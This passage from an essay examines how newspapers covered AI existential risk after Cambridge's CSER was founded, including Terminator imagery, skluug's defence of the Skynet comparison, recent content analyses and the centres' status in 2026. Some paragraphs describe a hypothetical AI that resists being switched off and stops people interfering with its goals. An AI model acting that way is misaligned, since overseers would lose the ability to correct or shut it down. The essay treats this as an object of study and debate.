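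Price's theory allows for a slow effect, in which a respected university makes a subject a little more acceptable each year. This can't be ruled out, but Musk and Hawking also gave their warnings in those years, so a gradual gain in respect would look the same whether or not Cambridge had helped. If the AI writer Calum Chace was right that newspapers used the most Terminator pictures in 2015, that peak came three years after Cambridge first lent its name to the subject.

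CSER's other subjects are a weak test of whether the Cambridge name conferred respect. The centre also covered engineered viruses from 2012, and Musk wasn't talking about them on Twitter, so any respect they gained would be easier to attribute to the university. But they had less to gain than AI risk did, because scientists and governments already took biological weapons seriously and reporters could write about a plague without Cambridge's backing.

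### Stories that explained the argument

Readers may have learned more of the founders' argument in 2012 than in 2016. In 2012, even Grist's mocking article included Price's remark about machines that were "not malicious". In 2016, Hawking spoke of AI with "a will of its own" without explaining how that might come about, so a reporter who copied him faithfully would have passed on less of the argument than a tabloid reporter who copied Price. The university was the same in both cases, and what readers learned depended on what the speaker said.

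Time with the researchers seems to have helped coverage more than Cambridge's name did. Sophie McBain's 2014 report explained the problem of giving a machine a safe goal. She had visited both Cambridge and Oxford, and got that explanation from a researcher at Oxford.

Counting references to the Terminator is a doubtful way to measure misunderstanding of AI risk. In the early 2020s, skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the film is a largely fair picture of the danger because it shows machines that are more powerful than people and don't share their goals.

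skluug pointed out that the machines in "The Terminator" don't hate humanity, although people who object to the comparison usually say they do. In the first film, the military computer Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat, and in the second it fights back when they try to switch it off. AI safety researchers describe much the same motive when they argue that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people interfering with it. skluug thought many experts denied the resemblance because they were afraid of sounding silly, and that denying it was dishonest and bad strategy. A listener who is told that the danger is nothing like "The Terminator", and then hears that machines might kill everyone, will reasonably be confused.

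This is a good reply to people who accuse the film of showing "evil" machines. It works less well against Price's example of the gorillas, which are dying out though they threatened no one. A reader who thinks of Skynet will understand why a machine might fight its makers, but not why it might destroy them without noticing. skluug also conceded that the film shows a fairly even war, which is misleading when the opponent is far cleverer than people.

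The fall in Terminator references reflects a change in style, but it is almost no evidence about how well the argument was understood. The Sun's 2012 story had a Terminator at the top and still explained the argument well, and other stories could leave the Terminator out and fail to explain it at all.

### The Terminator since 2016

Film comparisons came up even in friendly interviews with the Cambridge researchers. The journalist Richard Sergay interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which was funding some of CSER's work. He quoted Price's phrase from the 2012 release about intelligence escaping "the constraints of biology", and later raised the Hollywood version of the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that a film needs a protagonist and a story, while real events might be less exciting. He worried that people who concentrated on HAL or the Terminator would consider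 only a few of the things that could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky said more bluntly, in a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article.

In a much larger, related study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of those 16,312 articles, which is less than 3 per cent of all the articles collected, and in 9 per cent of the European articles that reported harm or risk. About half of the 16,312 mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception.

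The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and the model's sorting was mediocre when they checked it against 1,060 human-coded examples. The exact percentages may therefore be off, but newspapers probably did write far more about jobs and deception than about extinction. This fits Vicsek and colleagues' *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year before generative AI took off. It also found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses than in speculative futures.

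Pictures have changed as well, at least in serious German papers. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) coded 818 images from articles about AI in six newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 per cent of the things pictured in 2019 and 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People were by far the most common subject in both periods. The study left out tabloids because initial searches turned up few illustrated articles on AI there, and it counted robots of every kind, not only menacing ones. It also cites an automated study of news pictures in which robots were the most common image of AI and became more common between 2015 and 2019, so the decline may be recent or may depend on which outlets researchers choose.

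Robots made up a smaller share of the German papers' pictures of AI in the second period, but the number of robots rose from roughly 35 to 67 because the papers printed so many more pictures of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) makes the same point about text. Coverage of AI grew so much after November 2022 that almost any related theme took up more space than before, whatever its share.

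The press still uses the old Terminator framing. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a headline from the months after ChatGPT's release that said "evil superhuman AI robots" might rise up "like the Terminator". In October 2025 an Australian technology site listed Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) under the words "T-1000 Terminator", a reference to the killer robot in the second film. Three of the five experts had answered no. These are single examples, and none of the content analyses counted references to the film. Nobody appears to have repeated Manfred's exercise on recent news, so it is impossible to say whether Terminator references are more or less common now than in 2012 or 2016.

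### The two centres in late 2026

Both centres still exist. In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* describes as bringing together CSER, CFI and a newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute's *People* page lists Sonja Amadae as director of CSER and Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI. Stephen Cave, who ran CFI when Hawking opened it, is its academic director and co-directs the institute, and Shahar Avin, CSER's first full-time researcher, is still on the staff. Oxford's FHI, whose researchers had helped to start CSER, closed in April 2024. Oxford's reputation did not keep FHI open, so Cambridge's is unlikely to be the only reason CSER and CFI survived. Their place in the university looks secure, but that does not show that they influence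 the press. The institute now describes CSER's subject as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse", which covers both the setbacks Rees had in mind in 2003 and the deaths Jaan Tallinn feared.
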